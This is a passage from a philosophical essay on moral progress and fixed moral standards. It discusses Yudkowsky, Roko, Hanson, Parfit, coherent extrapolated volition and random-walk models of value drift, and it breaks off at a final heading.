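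A simpler argument against using consistency as the measure is that it would rank the values of the agents who care only about copies above ours. Those agents can compare any two futures by counting copies, so they never contradict themselves. Human values are numerous and conflict with each other, and Yudkowsky doubted that even reflection would make them fully coherent. Anyone who finds this ranking absurd is judging values by something other than consistency.

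### Goals that suit almost everyone

Another candidate came from a reader of Yudkowsky's blog who called himself Roko. Some things are useful for almost any purpose. A doctor, a painter and a thief all benefit from knowledge and from being able to travel. Roko proposed that if the great majority of possible agents would pursue something as a means, we should value it for its own sake. He thought this would make morality more objective, because the number of agents who would pursue something does not depend on who is counting.

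Yudkowsky replied on 22 August 2008 in "Invisible Frameworks". He pointed out that no action is literally universal, because for any action some possible mind would refuse to perform it. To say what most minds would do, we first have to decide how much weight to give each kind of mind. His main objection was that Roko's proposal would lose the purpose that made such actions useful. Most agents would find travel useful, as we do when we drive to a dinner party, but if we therefore valued travel for its own sake, we would drive around without a destination.

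Roko had suggested more attractive goals, such as creativity. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko was rejecting the unattractive ones because they made him uncomfortable rather than because his rule excluded them. A reader offered a harsher example than driving. Almost any agent would find it useful to destroy every other agent whose aims might differ from its own, so Roko's rule would apparently tell us to value doing so.

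A critic named Carl had raised a related problem on Roko's blog. An agent that wants as much suffering as possible and an agent that wants as much pleasure as possible will both seek power, but each will want the other to have less of it. Roko answered that he meant only that each agent, considered alone, would find the same things useful. This is true, but it is a much weaker agreement than he needed, because two agents can both want power and still disagree about who should have it.

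Yudkowsky's deeper point was that people find the proposal convincing because they already value universality. "How many agents would do this?" has a definite answer, but so does "How much health is there in this town?" if we define health precisely. Someone who thinks that the count of agents should change our values, and that the amount of health should not, is already relying on a standard that gives weight to universality. Humans tend to find universal principles appealing, and Yudkowsky thought that this tendency, like our concern for health, came from evolution. So the proposal uses one human value to overrule the others. He called such an unnoticed standard an invisible framework, and he thought that people who say the correct morality is the one that helps you survive are relying on one too.

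After thinking it over, Roko largely accepted the criticism. He granted that a preference for universal values is itself a preference that one can reject. He still thought that some systems of value might objectively stand out from the rest, but he now wondered whether anyone would care.

His idea helps explain why fitter values might spread. If power and resources are useful for almost any aim, groups that come to want them for their own sake may outcompete groups that spend their time on music or friendship. We might then expect later generations to value power more than we do, but this would not be a reason to approve of the change.

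### Boredom and the chess computer

Yudkowsky's "Value is Fragile" (January 2009) went further. He claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. The argument about newer values supports only the conclusion that change is not automatically an improvement. It does not follow that most large changes would be disastrous by our standard, as Yudkowsky claimed here.

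His reason was that leaving out a single value might ruin the result. A mind that shared nearly all our values but did not object to repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not discovery itself, might spend its time feeling that it had made discoveries. Or a machine might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them.

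Yudkowsky argued that a successful mind need not share human boredom, even though natural selection gave it to us because it was useful. He distinguished exploring new options from exploiting the best one found so far. Someone who will eat out a thousand times in a strange city should try a number of restaurants and then keep going back to the best. An efficient agent explores only as much as this requires, but people want novelty for its own sake, even when they know the new thing will probably be worse. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' emotions because they tended to help them reproduce, but we don't have those emotions in order to reproduce, and we keep them when they don't serve that end.

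A reader who disagreed compared human values to the function that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, used to evaluate positions. The function had 8,000 parts. If engineers lost them all, he argued, they could work out new ones from knowing that the aim was to win at chess, and insisting on the originals would only hold the computer back. He thought human values were likewise "a bunch of implementation details" and not the real target. On this view, descendants who replaced our values with more effective ones would still be serving the purpose of our values.

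Another reader replied that the comparison fails if we imagine a Deep Blue with emotions. If it took satisfaction in the 8,000 parts themselves, whether or not they led to victory, losing them would be a disaster for it, whatever its programmers had wanted. This seems right. Natural selection has no authority that would make its results our duty, and a person who learns that friendship helped her ancestors survive has no reason to drop a friend who doesn't help her survive.

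We may still want to give up some of what evolution left us. One reader said he would hardly hesitate to replace his taste for salt and sugar with something more interesting. Yudkowsky could agree, since he thought we abandon an old rule for the sake of a higher rule that we also hold. Here the higher rule was the reader's preference for interesting tastes over dull ones.

The claim of fragility is less secure than the inference. Yudkowsky was thinking of minds that might want almost anything and would pursue it relentlessly. Another commenter objected that an agent can impose a single goal on the whole future only if it gains an overwhelming advantage over all others, and that competition between many agents would produce a more varied future. People in 2500 will also have human parents and probably human brains, so they are unlikely to have lost the dislike of repetition. Yudkowsky himself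 thought that even an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, and might well have something like our boredom, though probably not a sense of humour.

### Hanson on luck and law

The American economist Robin Hanson, who had shared a blog with Yudkowsky, commented that he had read all the posts and still disagreed with this conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values, or whether such good values would be unlikely only in the stage after ours. If the process that led to us went well without a guide, perhaps the next stage does not need one either.

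Yudkowsky answered that we use human values when we judge the path to those values fortunate. Any species that reflected on its history would probably be pleased with the result, as the Pebblesorters would be pleased that evolution had taught them to care about heaps. So our approval of what evolution has produced is not evidence that we would approve of what it produces next. This answers Hanson's question, but it also means that Yudkowsky cannot count our approval of human values as independent evidence that they are good.

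Hanson had already written a paper on disputes between us and our descendants over how far we should constrain them to be like us, which the blogger Peter (2005) discussed in *Truth and Human Nature*. Hanson attributed some of these disputes to "moral arrogance", meaning that at least one side overestimates its ability to know what is best. Peter agreed that this was part of the explanation.

In October 2009, two dozen experts at a workshop had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, but Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, thought they had missed the main point. If you had to move to another country, he argued, you would look for one where people valued your skills, sold things you liked at low prices and did not rob or kill you, rather than choose by people's answers to a survey of values. He would judge immigrants in the same way. Newcomers might annoy you by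 crowding your favourite hiking trails, or please you because their taste in food brought better restaurants, but it would matter much more whether they kept the peace.

Hanson applied this to robots. While they were not much more capable than people, he argued, we should want them to be productive partners who obeyed a shared law. Once they were vastly more capable, we would be more like pensioners choosing where to retire. We would have little to sell, but if the robots respected our property as they respected each other's, we could live comfortably in whatever strange world they made. He concluded that we should tolerate a wide range of values and try hardest to preserve good law.

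Hanson's argument does not conflict with premise 1, because it appeals to things we already want, such as safety and prosperity. It is a claim about which differences in values should worry us. Its weakness is that our standard covers more than our own safety. A country that kept slaves might trade with us honestly and never threaten us, and we would still think its values worse than ours and wish it would change. Such "meddling preferences" mattered a great deal to abolitionists. Hanson allowed that people may have them, but he expected them to matter less than peace and productivity.

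Hanson's comparison also works better for neighbours than for descendants. A shared law protects people who are alive to benefit from it, as his pensioners are. Most of us will not be alive in 2500, so we care mainly about how people will live then, and their respect for our property would not satisfy that concern. One commenter asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and argued that no law would keep the peace for long unless it prevented anyone from seizing central power.

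Hanson was still pursuing the dispute sixteen years later. In September 2025 he published *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his paraphrase of one of their arguments, knowing that natural selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. If that is true of minds in general, we should also worry about what human descendants will want when they grow up in conditions unlike ours.

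### Judging descendants and controlling them

The inference does not show that change is bad. The age of a value system, including ours, makes it neither better nor worse. Suppose our descendants bring about a future with joy 12 and knowledge 10. By our standard it scores 34, which is more than A scores. In "Value is Fragile" Yudkowsky objected to a future that had lost its connection with human values, but he said that a good future would probably be full of strange beings with pleasures he could not begin to share.

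Judging our descendants' values to be worse than ours does not entitle us to control them. A woman may correctly think that her neighbour's values are worse than hers without having any right to change them by force, because whether she may interfere is a separate moral question. Our standard includes a concern for people's control over their own lives, which is a reason to let later generations make decisions we would think mistaken.

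The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which a man tries to control his own future self. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to. We can agree with the young man's ideals and still think she should do what the older man asks, because it is now his life and his land. Or we may think she should keep her promise because she made it. Either way, judging which man has the better values isn't enough to decide what she should do.

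The case for restraint is in one respect stronger with descendants, because the nobleman chose to bind himself and they will not have chosen to be bound. But we can't avoid influencing them. Parents teach their children something about how to live even if they try not to, and the laws, debts and buildings we leave behind will make some ways of life easier than others. A school can teach children that cruelty is wrong and also teach them to ask why. By our own standard this is better than teaching them never to question it, because some of our present moral judgments are probably mistaken and the children may discover which.

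## Whether moral progress is still possible (from 2008)

There is little point in teaching children to question our judgements unless they can come to know better than we do. Critics doubt that a believer in a fixed standard can allow this. Their objection goes as follows:

1. "Right" refers to the standard that present human values set.
2. If our descendants' values differ from ours, they depart from that standard.
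3. Values that depart from the standard are worse by that standard.
4. So no later change in values can be an improvement, and moral progress ends with us.

The conclusion that moral progress ends with us is hard to believe, because a slaveholder in 1800 could have argued in the same way that it ended with him. It is also suspiciously flattering, since it makes our generation the high point of moral history just because we are the ones speaking.

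Whether the argument works depends on what "present values" are. Suppose they are our present verdicts, and morality consists of ten equally weighted yes-or-no questions. If our answers are the standard, we score ten out of ten by definition. Descendants who change any three answers score seven, whatever their reasons. The best they can do is agree with us about everything, so on this reading the objection succeeds.

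Now suppose that we apply the standard imperfectly and that two of our ten answers are wrong by it, so we score eight. Descendants who correct both mistakes and make one new one score nine, while those who keep both mistakes and change three of our correct answers score five. Step 2 is false on this reading, because people who depart from our answers may get closer to the standard.

Progress still has a limit, since a generation that scored ten could not improve its answers. But anyone who believes in moral truth has to accept such a limit, because nobody can improve on a correct answer. A critic can object only that the limit is in the wrong place, because it depends on a standard we happen to have.

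### Three ways to do better than we do

Defenders of the fixed standard can describe at least three kinds of progress. The simplest is correcting a mistake. On Yudkowsky's theory, our present values only approximate the standard, and a later generation might approximate it better. Similarly, if a shopkeeper adds up a bill wrongly and his daughter corrects the total, she improves on his answer by the same rules of arithmetic he was trying to follow.

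Progress can also come from arguments that nobody has thought of yet. *The Meaning of Right* already includes these in the standard, along with whatever makes something count as an argument. Suppose a woman settles moral questions by asking what her grandparents taught her. They taught her, among other things, to hear a stranger out before judging him. She does so, and his story persuades her that her grandparents treated strangers badly. From then on she counts a stranger's suffering as a reason, even where her grandparents would not have. Her new way of reasoning would once have seemed wrong to her, but she reached it by a step her old way of reasoning allowed. Our descendants may similarly argue in ways we would not recognise and still be working out the standard we started from.

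A problem with this answer is that we can't be certain what counts as right under a standard that includes arguments we have not heard. Suppose a long series of sound arguments, each persuasive to people who had accepted the ones before, would lead us to accept slavery again. Yudkowsky's theory would then imply that slavery had been right all along. He could reply that this is extremely unlikely, and that drugs or propaganda would not count as arguments. But if a defender of the theory guarantees that slavery is wrong whatever the arguments, she makes one of our present verdicts part of the standard. The more verdicts she protects in this way, the less room she leaves for later generations to correct us.

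Finally, people can live up to a standard better without changing their opinions. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in writing but owned slaves until he died. If he had freed them, he would have done better by a standard he already accepted. This kind of progress would be possible even if our present verdicts were the standard, because we often fail to act on them. The objection therefore applies only to progress in values, not to progress in conduct.

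### Bob and Sally on abortion

We can correct our mistakes only if we can be wrong about what our own standard implies. An objection that Chappell made in 2008 seemed to rule this out. When Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, they disagree. But Chappell argued that on Yudkowsky's theory, Bob's claim is true if and only if Bob's own moral norms prohibit abortion. Sally can accept that Bob's norms prohibit it and still say that it isn't wrong, so the theory leaves them nothing to disagree about. Since people obviously do disagree about morality, Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky must have been analysing something other than morality.

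Yudkowsky replied on 10 August 2008 that Bob may well be wrong about his own morality. He compared it to a Turing machine, an abstract computer that follows simple rules to read and write symbols on a tape. One such machine, with only six states and two symbols, writes about 4.640 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops. Its rules fit on a few lines, but nobody could tell the result by glancing at them. Yudkowsky thought Bob's morality was also a compact specification that takes a great deal of working out, while Chappell seemed to him to treat it as a list of opinions that Bob could simply read.

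He described several mistakes that Bob might be making:

- Bob may have his facts wrong, for example if he believes that a fetus is aware of the world outside the womb.
- He may have formed his idea of a person while he was confused about consciousness. If he understood consciousness better, he might state different rules about which beings matter for their own sake.
- He may have rejected his Christian upbringing as a source of moral guidance, although it still distorts how he weighs the considerations he does accept.
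- He may believe that God's word determines what is right, and hold some of his moral opinions only for that reason.

Correcting the first mistake would change only what Bob values as a means to something else, but correcting the second would change what he says he values for its own sake. The third bears on Koons's problem of how to recognise a response that upbringing has corrupted. Bob thinks his upbringing should not influence him, so we can call its influence a distortion without appealing to any standard but his own. This does not help with a slaveholder who is content with how his parents raised him.

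Yudkowsky then explained that for Bob and Sally to disagree, they must be talking about the same thing, and at least one of them must be able to be wrong about it. Suppose each thinks that most people would share their view after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. Then they have good reason to treat "is abortion wrong?" as a single question, even though neither can inspect their own standard. If their standards turned out to be different, both would have been mistaken in thinking that they disagreed.

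Chappell took it as given that Bob and Sally disagree. Yudkowsky considered this a reasonable assumption that evidence might overturn, and he thought people should be very slow to give it up. A machine that wants only paperclips and a machine that wants only pencils will act differently but have nothing to argue about. He warned against saying the same of people whose arguments we dislike. He thought that even a psychopath shares a standard with us if, once fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about other people.

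The reply shows that people can make moral mistakes on Yudkowsky's theory, which is enough to defeat the claim that progress must end with us. It doesn't show that every apparent disagreement is real. Yudkowsky agreed that if, after all the arguments, Bob's standard would prohibit abortion and Sally's would allow it, they would not be contradicting each other. Likewise, if our descendants reject one of our values, they may be correcting us or following a different standard, and it could be hard for anyone living at the time to tell which.

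### What the slaveholder got wrong

Yudkowsky's usual example of moral progress was the abolition of slavery. He doubted that anyone in the earliest times tried to argue that slaves were better off as slaves, though people did later. Victors simply enslaved the enemies they defeated. Somehow, he wrote, the lives of slaves went from having no value to having value. A defender of the fixed standard has to ask whether the slaveholder's own standard, fully worked out, would have condemned slavery.

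| Question | His standard would have condemned slavery | His standard would have allowed slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Was slavery wrong, in our sense of the word? | Yes | Yes |
| Was he mistaken about what was right in his own sense? | Yes | No |
| Was abolition an improvement by our standard? | Yes | Yes |
| Was it an improvement by his? | Yes | No |

There is some evidence that many slaveholders belong in the first column. Those who claimed that slavery was good for the slaves were admitting that the slaves' welfare mattered, and they were wrong about the facts. In 379, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned slavery altogether. He argued that nobody could own a being made in God's image. His congregation already believed that God had made human beings in his image, so Gregory was asking them to apply that belief.

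But slaveholders must have known how much slaves suffered, because they saw the suffering every day and caused much of it. And slavery lasted for many centuries after Gregory's argument among people who shared his religion. Perhaps slaveholders avoided thinking about his argument because slaves were useful to them, in which case they belong in the first column. Or perhaps some of them would have thought about it carefully and remained unmoved, which would put them in the second.

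On the view in the second column, abolition is progress only by our standard. Slavery was still wrong in ancient Greece, in our sense of "wrong", but we can't say that this slaveholder gave the wrong answer to the question he was asking. If he called the abolitionists' values worse than his own, he spoke truly in his sense of "worse", as the two doctors do in the Moral Twin Earth story.

We can now answer the slaveholder who argued that progress had ended with him. If he belongs in the first column, he mistook his verdicts for his standard. We can avoid that mistake by being less sure of our own verdicts. If he belongs in the second column, he reasoned correctly from a standard that we don't share. Anyone convinced that he was mistaken even then, in a sense that doesn't depend on anyone's standard, will have to reject the theory.

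### If Archimedes had fixed the future

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Archimedes's Chronophone*, imagined a telephone that lets a modern person give advice to Archimedes in Syracuse in the third century BC. The telephone converts the caller's words into what Archimedes would have thought if he had followed the same method of thinking. If a caller recommends votes for women because educated people of her time approve of it, he hears a recommendation of something educated people of his time approved of, such as a virtuous tyrant. If she constructs a clever argument for equality before the law because her society already favours that conclusion, he hears a clever argument for a conclusion his own society favoured, such as the privileges of rich male landowners. He will hear a genuine doubt about the accepted opinions of his time only if she genuinely doubts those of hers.

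Yudkowsky asked how anyone first turned against slavery. People who look for arguments against slavery have already turned against it, so the change can't have begun that way. Somebody must have questioned an accepted opinion without knowing where the question would lead. Some people in the Greek world doubted slavery before Archimedes, since Aristotle mentions people who thought it was contrary to nature. The same reasoning suggests that we can't predict which of our own opinions our descendants will correct, because if we could already see a mistake, we would not be making it, or would at least know that we were.

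In August 2008 Yudkowsky used Archimedes to test plans for a powerful machine that would act on human values. Roko had said he would consult only people whose outlook on life was fairly similar to his own, perhaps between a thousand and a million of them. Yudkowsky thought this far too confident. He answered that a good plan must be one that would have turned out well if Archimedes had been able to carry it out. Archimedes no doubt saw important philosophical differences between Syracuse and the Romans attacking it, but hardly anyone today could say what they were.

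Suppose Archimedes had built a machine to enforce the moral verdicts of his time forever. Slavery would have become permanent. We would call this a disaster, and it would also have been one by his own standard if that standard condemned slavery on reflection. If the machine had instead acted on the values he would have had after hearing all the arguments, the result would have been good by his standard, but good by ours only if the two standards were much the same.

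One reader asked what Yudkowsky meant when he wrote that in the long view we may not be much "wiser" than Archimedes, and whether he still hoped for a single eternal morality. On Yudkowsky's theory, "wiser" must mean wiser by some standard. If Archimedes's verdicts fell short of his own standard, making them permanent would have been a mistake by his standard and by ours. This is a strong reason not to make our own verdicts permanent. The same reasoning gives weaker support to the hope that Archimedes's values, once he had heard all the arguments, would have produced a future we would welcome, because that depends on whether he and we share a standard.

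### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) had already suggested an alternative to making anyone's verdicts permanent. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he proposed that an artificial intelligence powerful enough to shape the whole future should begin by working out what humankind would want under better conditions.

He illustrated the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is really in box B. Fred has chosen box A, but in the sense that Yudkowsky called volition, he wants box B. To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what they would want if their knowledge and thinking were better. Humankind's coherent extrapolated volition is, in short, what we would wish for if we met the following conditions, to the extent that our wishes would agree:

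- We knew more, as Fred would if he could see inside the boxes.
- We thought faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way if she had another week to think.
- We were more like the people we wish we were. If Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and wants to become less hateful, then killing Steve is not part of his volition.
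- We had grown up further together, since people change their minds by talking to each other and not only by thinking alone.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent. Where people's wishes would diverge, or depend on decisions that humanity has not yet made, the machine should leave the options open. People's extrapolated wishes could also change the method of extrapolation or replace it.

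One aim of Yudkowsky's proposal was to allow for moral progress. He thought that moral ideas had improved greatly over the past few thousand years, and worried that we might look like barbarians to people only a few years later. He suggested that some practice that seems as normal to us as slavery once did might turn out to be a crime. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools. He complained that other people proposed giving machines a short list of moral principles without asking what would happen if the principles were wrong. Under his proposal, "the rules change now" if we would predictably be horrified later.

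He was also wary of values that we could not yet understand. He called a volition short-distance if we would readily agree with it once someone explained it, medium-distance if we would need long education and argument first, and long-distance if it would be incomprehensible to us. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for no reason that we could grasp, Yudkowsky thought that this might be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to make everybody fill their lives with them. He soon decided that rules about how much weight to give distant wishes might not belong in the machine's first instructions. Still, the example shows why it is difficult to allow for progress, since the further we let our values develop, the less we can check whether the result is an improvement.

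Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal about what to do, whereas Yudkowsky's 2008 theory is about what "right" means. Someone could accept one without the other. Both begin with what people value now and allow for improvement without assuming that whatever people value later is better.

### Goetz's doubts about reflection

Phil Goetz, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, thought the proposal was attractive mainly because it seemed to fit a comforting story about moral progress. Goetz (2011), in *Value evolution*, divided the story into the claims that morality has improved, that reflection caused the improvement, and that the improvement has brought us closer to reflective equilibrium. People in reflective equilibrium would have values so coherent that further reflection would not change them.

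He thought there could be no evidence for the first claim. If history can show that values have improved, he argued, it could also have shown them getting worse. He challenged readers to describe a society that believes for a hundred years that its ancestors had better values, yet keeps its own. People who really thought the older values were better would adopt them, he argued, so every society will find that history has been leading up to its own values.

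One reader pointed out that most people in history have believed that values were decaying, as in the Greek story of the Ages of Man. Another replied that such people usually thought their ancestors had lived up to the same values more faithfully, not that their ancestors had better values. Goetz's point still holds after this exchange, and it is the same as the point about scoring ten out of ten. If we measure the past by our present verdicts, we will always find that the present is best.

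If we apply our standard imperfectly, however, history can give us evidence of whether our moral judgments have improved, provided we know in detail why people changed their minds. Suppose historians found that our approval of some practice began with a propaganda campaign that relied on false claims and was run by the industry that profited from the practice. We might go on approving of it out of habit, but we would have a reason to think our ancestors' judgment was better than ours. If historians instead found that people changed their minds after learning what the practice did to its victims, we would have a reason to think our current view was an improvement. A related challenge is to show that the overall record differs from a random walk.

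Against the second claim, Goetz argued that people adopt moral reforms when the reforms benefit those in power. In his account of American abolition, the northern states had short growing seasons, so hiring workers when needed was cheaper than keeping slaves all year. As machines made slavery uneconomical for more people, the machines' owners could use opposition to slavery against their competitors.

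Readers found serious errors in this history. Machines did not pick most American cotton until the middle of the twentieth century. Factories could have used slaves all year, so a short growing season doesn't explain why the industrial North did without them. Slavery had also ended in most of the tropical colonies of the Americas before it ended in the United States in 1865. In the English-speaking world, Quakers and evangelical Christians led the large campaigns against it.

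Even if Goetz had been right about the causes, abolition could still have been an improvement, because a change can have selfish causes and good results. The causes would, however, affect what kind of improvement it was. In *The Concept of Moral Progress*, the philosopher Albersmeier (2022) distinguishes moral progress from improvements in the state of the world that don't come from people acting as moral agents. If slaveholders had freed their slaves only because machines were cheaper, the world would have become better without the slaveholders becoming better people. Their decision would also not be evidence that their own standard had condemned slavery.

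Another reader suggested that many past practices survived because people saw no alternative, not because they valued the practices themselves. A Roman visiting our time might be less shocked by the absence of slaves than surprised that we could feed everyone without them. Similarly, most people who support prisons today don't enjoy putting people in cages, but fear that crime would otherwise rise. If this is right, much moral progress consists of finding better ways to get what people already wanted. But others replied that a visitor from the past might be disgusted to see women with authority over men, and that many people today believe in punishing criminals for its own sake. They would still believe this if someone found a better way to prevent crime.

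Goetz's third argument was that values are moving away from equilibrium, because cultural change has been accelerating and each discovery makes people re-examine their earlier beliefs. He thought that the virtues in Homer's *Iliad* fitted together fairly well, and that Christianity introduced far more conflict among values by telling people to love their enemies. Even a very intelligent machine, he argued, would have to keep revising its values because it would make discoveries of its own. He compared values to species, which keep evolving without reaching a final state.

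A reader replied that coherent extrapolated volition starts with the values we have now, including those that conflict, and resolves the conflicts as we would want if we had the time and ability to think them through. It doesn't forecast what people will value, so the history of Christianity is not direct evidence against it, just as a history of mistaken calculations is not evidence about arithmetic. The reply leaves open the separate question of whether careful reflection would ever reach a stable result.

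Moral progress is possible even if reflection leaves some questions unsettled. Suppose that different people, or one person who heard the arguments in different orders, would reach different views about eating meat, but that all of them would condemn slavery. Abolition would then be an improvement by every version of the standard. But there would be no fact, at least by a standard fixed in this way, about whether a later generation had improved by giving up meat. The more such cases there are, the less we can use the fixed standard to judge later generations.

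### Progress without a destination

The British philosopher Philip Kitcher offered an account on which progress does not need a final standard. According to Albersmeier, Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) treats morality as a set of rules that serve social order, and moral progress as the rules coming to perform their function better. Kitcher thought that our distant ancestors lived in small groups whose members cared about each other, but not reliably. When they failed to respond to each other's needs, the group quarrelled. They began to agree on rules to make up for these failures, and later societies have kept revising them.

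Progress in technology often works like this. Anaesthetics improved surgery by solving the problem of pain during operations. Nobody needed a description of perfect surgery to see the improvement, and there may be no such thing. Similarly, on Kitcher's account, the abolitionists made progress by removing a terrible failure to respond to other people's needs, whether or not they were approaching an ideal morality.

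Kitcher's account has an advantage over the fixed standard. People in 2500 may face problems we can't imagine, and Kitcher can say that they make progress when they solve them, even if we would never have reached their solution however long we reflected. On the fixed standard, the solution is an improvement only if it does better by a standard we already have. In practice the two accounts will often agree, because our standard includes a concern for solving people's problems.

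It is difficult to say what counts as a problem. Slave revolts were a problem for slaveholders, and armed patrols helped to solve it. If the function of morality is simply to keep order, then a society with better patrols has made moral progress. Kitcher can reply that morality's original function was to make people respond to each other's needs, which patrols don't do. But then he needs a reason to judge later rules by that original function. Yudkowsky thought that our emotions need not serve the evolutionary purpose that produced them, and one could say the same about morality and its first purpose. If we accept Kitcher's measure because we care about people's needs, we are again judging by our own standard.

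Antirealists, who deny that there are moral facts independent of our attitudes, have also tried to explain progress. Albersmeier writes that they typically accept that apparent moral progress challenges their view. The American philosopher Jesse Prinz, an antirealist, answered this challenge in 2007 by appealing to nonmoral standards. For example, we can say that one moral code is more consistent than another, or relies on fewer false beliefs, without claiming that it is closer to the moral truth.

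Catherine Wilson answered the challenge by drawing on the philosophy of science. Scientific realists argue that it would be a miracle if scientific theories were so successful without being at least roughly true. Antirealists have replied that scientists discard unsuccessful theories, so it is no miracle that the remaining ones succeed. Similarly, an antirealist about morality can say that people abandon rules they can no longer defend to each other, so the surviving rules will look like an improvement to those who kept them, whether or not moral facts exist.

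This explains why we believe there has been progress, but it would equally explain why a slaveholding society was satisfied with its own surviving rules. Prinz's answer does better because it lets us criticise our own rules too. If slaveholders relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, we can say that abolitionists improved on them in that respect. But a code that permitted slavery could be consistent and free of factual error, and then Prinz's examples would give us no reason to prefer ours. A defender of the fixed standard could still call that code worse, but only in our sense of "worse".

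## Whether past moral change was progress or a random walk (2008–2025)

Moral progress may be possible even if it has not happened. Yudkowsky considered this idea in *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), shortly before publishing *The Meaning of Right*.

He had earlier written a dialogue between two characters, Obert and Subhan. Obert believes in moral progress and points to free speech, democracy, mass protests against wars and the end of slavery. Subhan answers that if we measure progress only by how closely a society resembles ours, history will look like steady improvement even if values have followed a random walk, in which chance decides the direction of each step.

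One reply is that we don't regard ourselves as the peak of morality, since we can imagine descendants who are better than us. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could do this concretely, by imagining a person who knows that a particular thing we believe is right is wrong. His own example was chimpanzees. He was unsure of their moral status, so he found it easy to imagine a future civilisation that regards them as people and condemns us for not freezing, in the hope of revival, those that died in captivity.

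He admitted that the example is no evidence that past changes were improvements. Believers in progress might still be like someone who charts how much each century differed from the present, sees the difference shrinking, and predicts that the future will differ from the present even less than the present does.

Yudkowsky also thought that defining moral progress could not settle whether it had happened. If progress just means that people help each other more, then a world where everybody helps all the time must be the best possible one. The computer scientist John McCarthy had compared such a life to a procession of ants following each other round in a circle. If progress means more democracy, we still have to explain how people with no concept of democracy as a good thing came to value it. A full answer to Subhan would show that values have moved in a direction and explain what moved them.

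### How drift looks from the present

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025) later described the random walk in a way that makes it easy to calculate. He imagined that a culture's values vary along 26 parameters, one for each letter of the alphabet, each running from −1 to +1. One society might value racial equality at +0.8, while another might value it at −0.3 because its members think they ought to favour their own race.

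Let every parameter change at each step by a random amount that averages zero and has variance *s*², with no connection between one change and another. The present value of a parameter then differs from its value *k* steps ago by the sum of *k* random changes. Variances of unconnected changes add up, so the expected squared difference is *s*²*k*. If there are *n* parameters, the expected squared distance between the whole set of values then and now is:

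E[distance²] = *n* · *s*² · *k*

For 26 parameters and *s* = 0.1, this is 0.26*k*. Its square root gives a typical distance:

| Steps before the present | Typical distance from present values |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 |

Nobody in this model is learning anything, yet their history looks like continual improvement. The improvement even seems to speed up, since closing the gap from 2.5 to 2.0 took nine steps and closing the last 0.5 took only one. Most individual histories are close to this average. If the random changes follow a normal distribution, in about 95 per cent of cases the distance 25 steps ago is between 1.9 and 3.2, and the distance four steps ago is between 0.7 and 1.3.

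The same formula applies to the future. Our descendants will typically be 1.0 away from us after four steps and 2.5 away after 25. By our measure, morality will get worse as fast as it got better. But people living 25 steps from now will judge by their own values and see improvement all the way from us to them. So in this model, the apparent improvement of the past is no reason to trust future change.

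A defender of the fixed standard may reply that distance should be measured from the standard itself, since our present verdicts are only an imperfect guide to it. But if the drift has nothing to do with our mistakes, we would still be the best generation, despite being wrong about some things. If our verdicts are a distance *d* from the standard, the expected squared distance of a society *k* steps away, in either direction, is *d*² + *n*·*s*²·*k*. With *d* = 0.5, people 25 steps before or after us are typically 2.6 from the standard.

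The defender has to challenge the assumption that the drift is unrelated to our mistakes. If people tend to change their minds because they notice errors, then change will on average bring them closer to the standard, and they can expect to do better in future. The dispute is therefore about what causes moral change, and we cannot infer that from the distances.

### Karnofsky and the opinions that sound good

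Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued roughly that we can call a past change progress because we approve of it, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* (2022). He had previously urged people to make ethical decisions that would still look good after much moral progress. Some readers objected that later generations will simply have different opinions, and that we regard growing acceptance of homosexuality as progress only because we judge the past by today's standards.

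Karnofsky called himself a "moral quasi-realist". He did not think morality was objective, but he cared what he would think of his present choices after more learning and reflection. He compared this to art, where he thought taste was subjective but had a mild interest in improving his own. He used "progress" only for changes that his reader would consider improvements, whether because they come closer to an objective truth, because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, or for some other good reason. He expected most people to feel that the acceptance of homosexuality was progress, and he did not try to persuade those who did not.

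This shows that people can talk sensibly about progress without believing in objective moral truth. But it does not answer Subhan, because people in a drifting society would also sincerely approve of the changes that led to their own opinions. One reader made this point to Karnofsky with a graph of simulated random walks that plotted each walk's distance from its endpoint over time.

The same reader did not believe that morals change at random, and was more worried about what drives the changes. In his model, an opinion spreads more easily if it sounds good and feels good to believe, helps people solve practical problems such as growing crops, makes them happier, or leads them to have more children. He supposed that practical success and having children counted for a lot in farming villages, while sounding good counts for more in rich societies. This might have helped bring about the acceptance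 of gay people, which Karnofsky's critic also welcomed, but it could later favour harmful opinions that sound admirable.

The reader admitted that he had made up the model on the spot, so it is not evidence about history. It does show that we can approve of a change without having reason to trust whatever produced it. Karnofsky replied that he had claimed only that some particular changes were progress, not that today's society was better overall or that we should defer to future people. The two then largely agreed. A woman who expects to think harder about a question over the next ten years has some reason to respect her future opinion, but we can't assume that a society will think harder about it over fifty years, because its members may only repeat fashionable opinions.

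### Telling drift from direction

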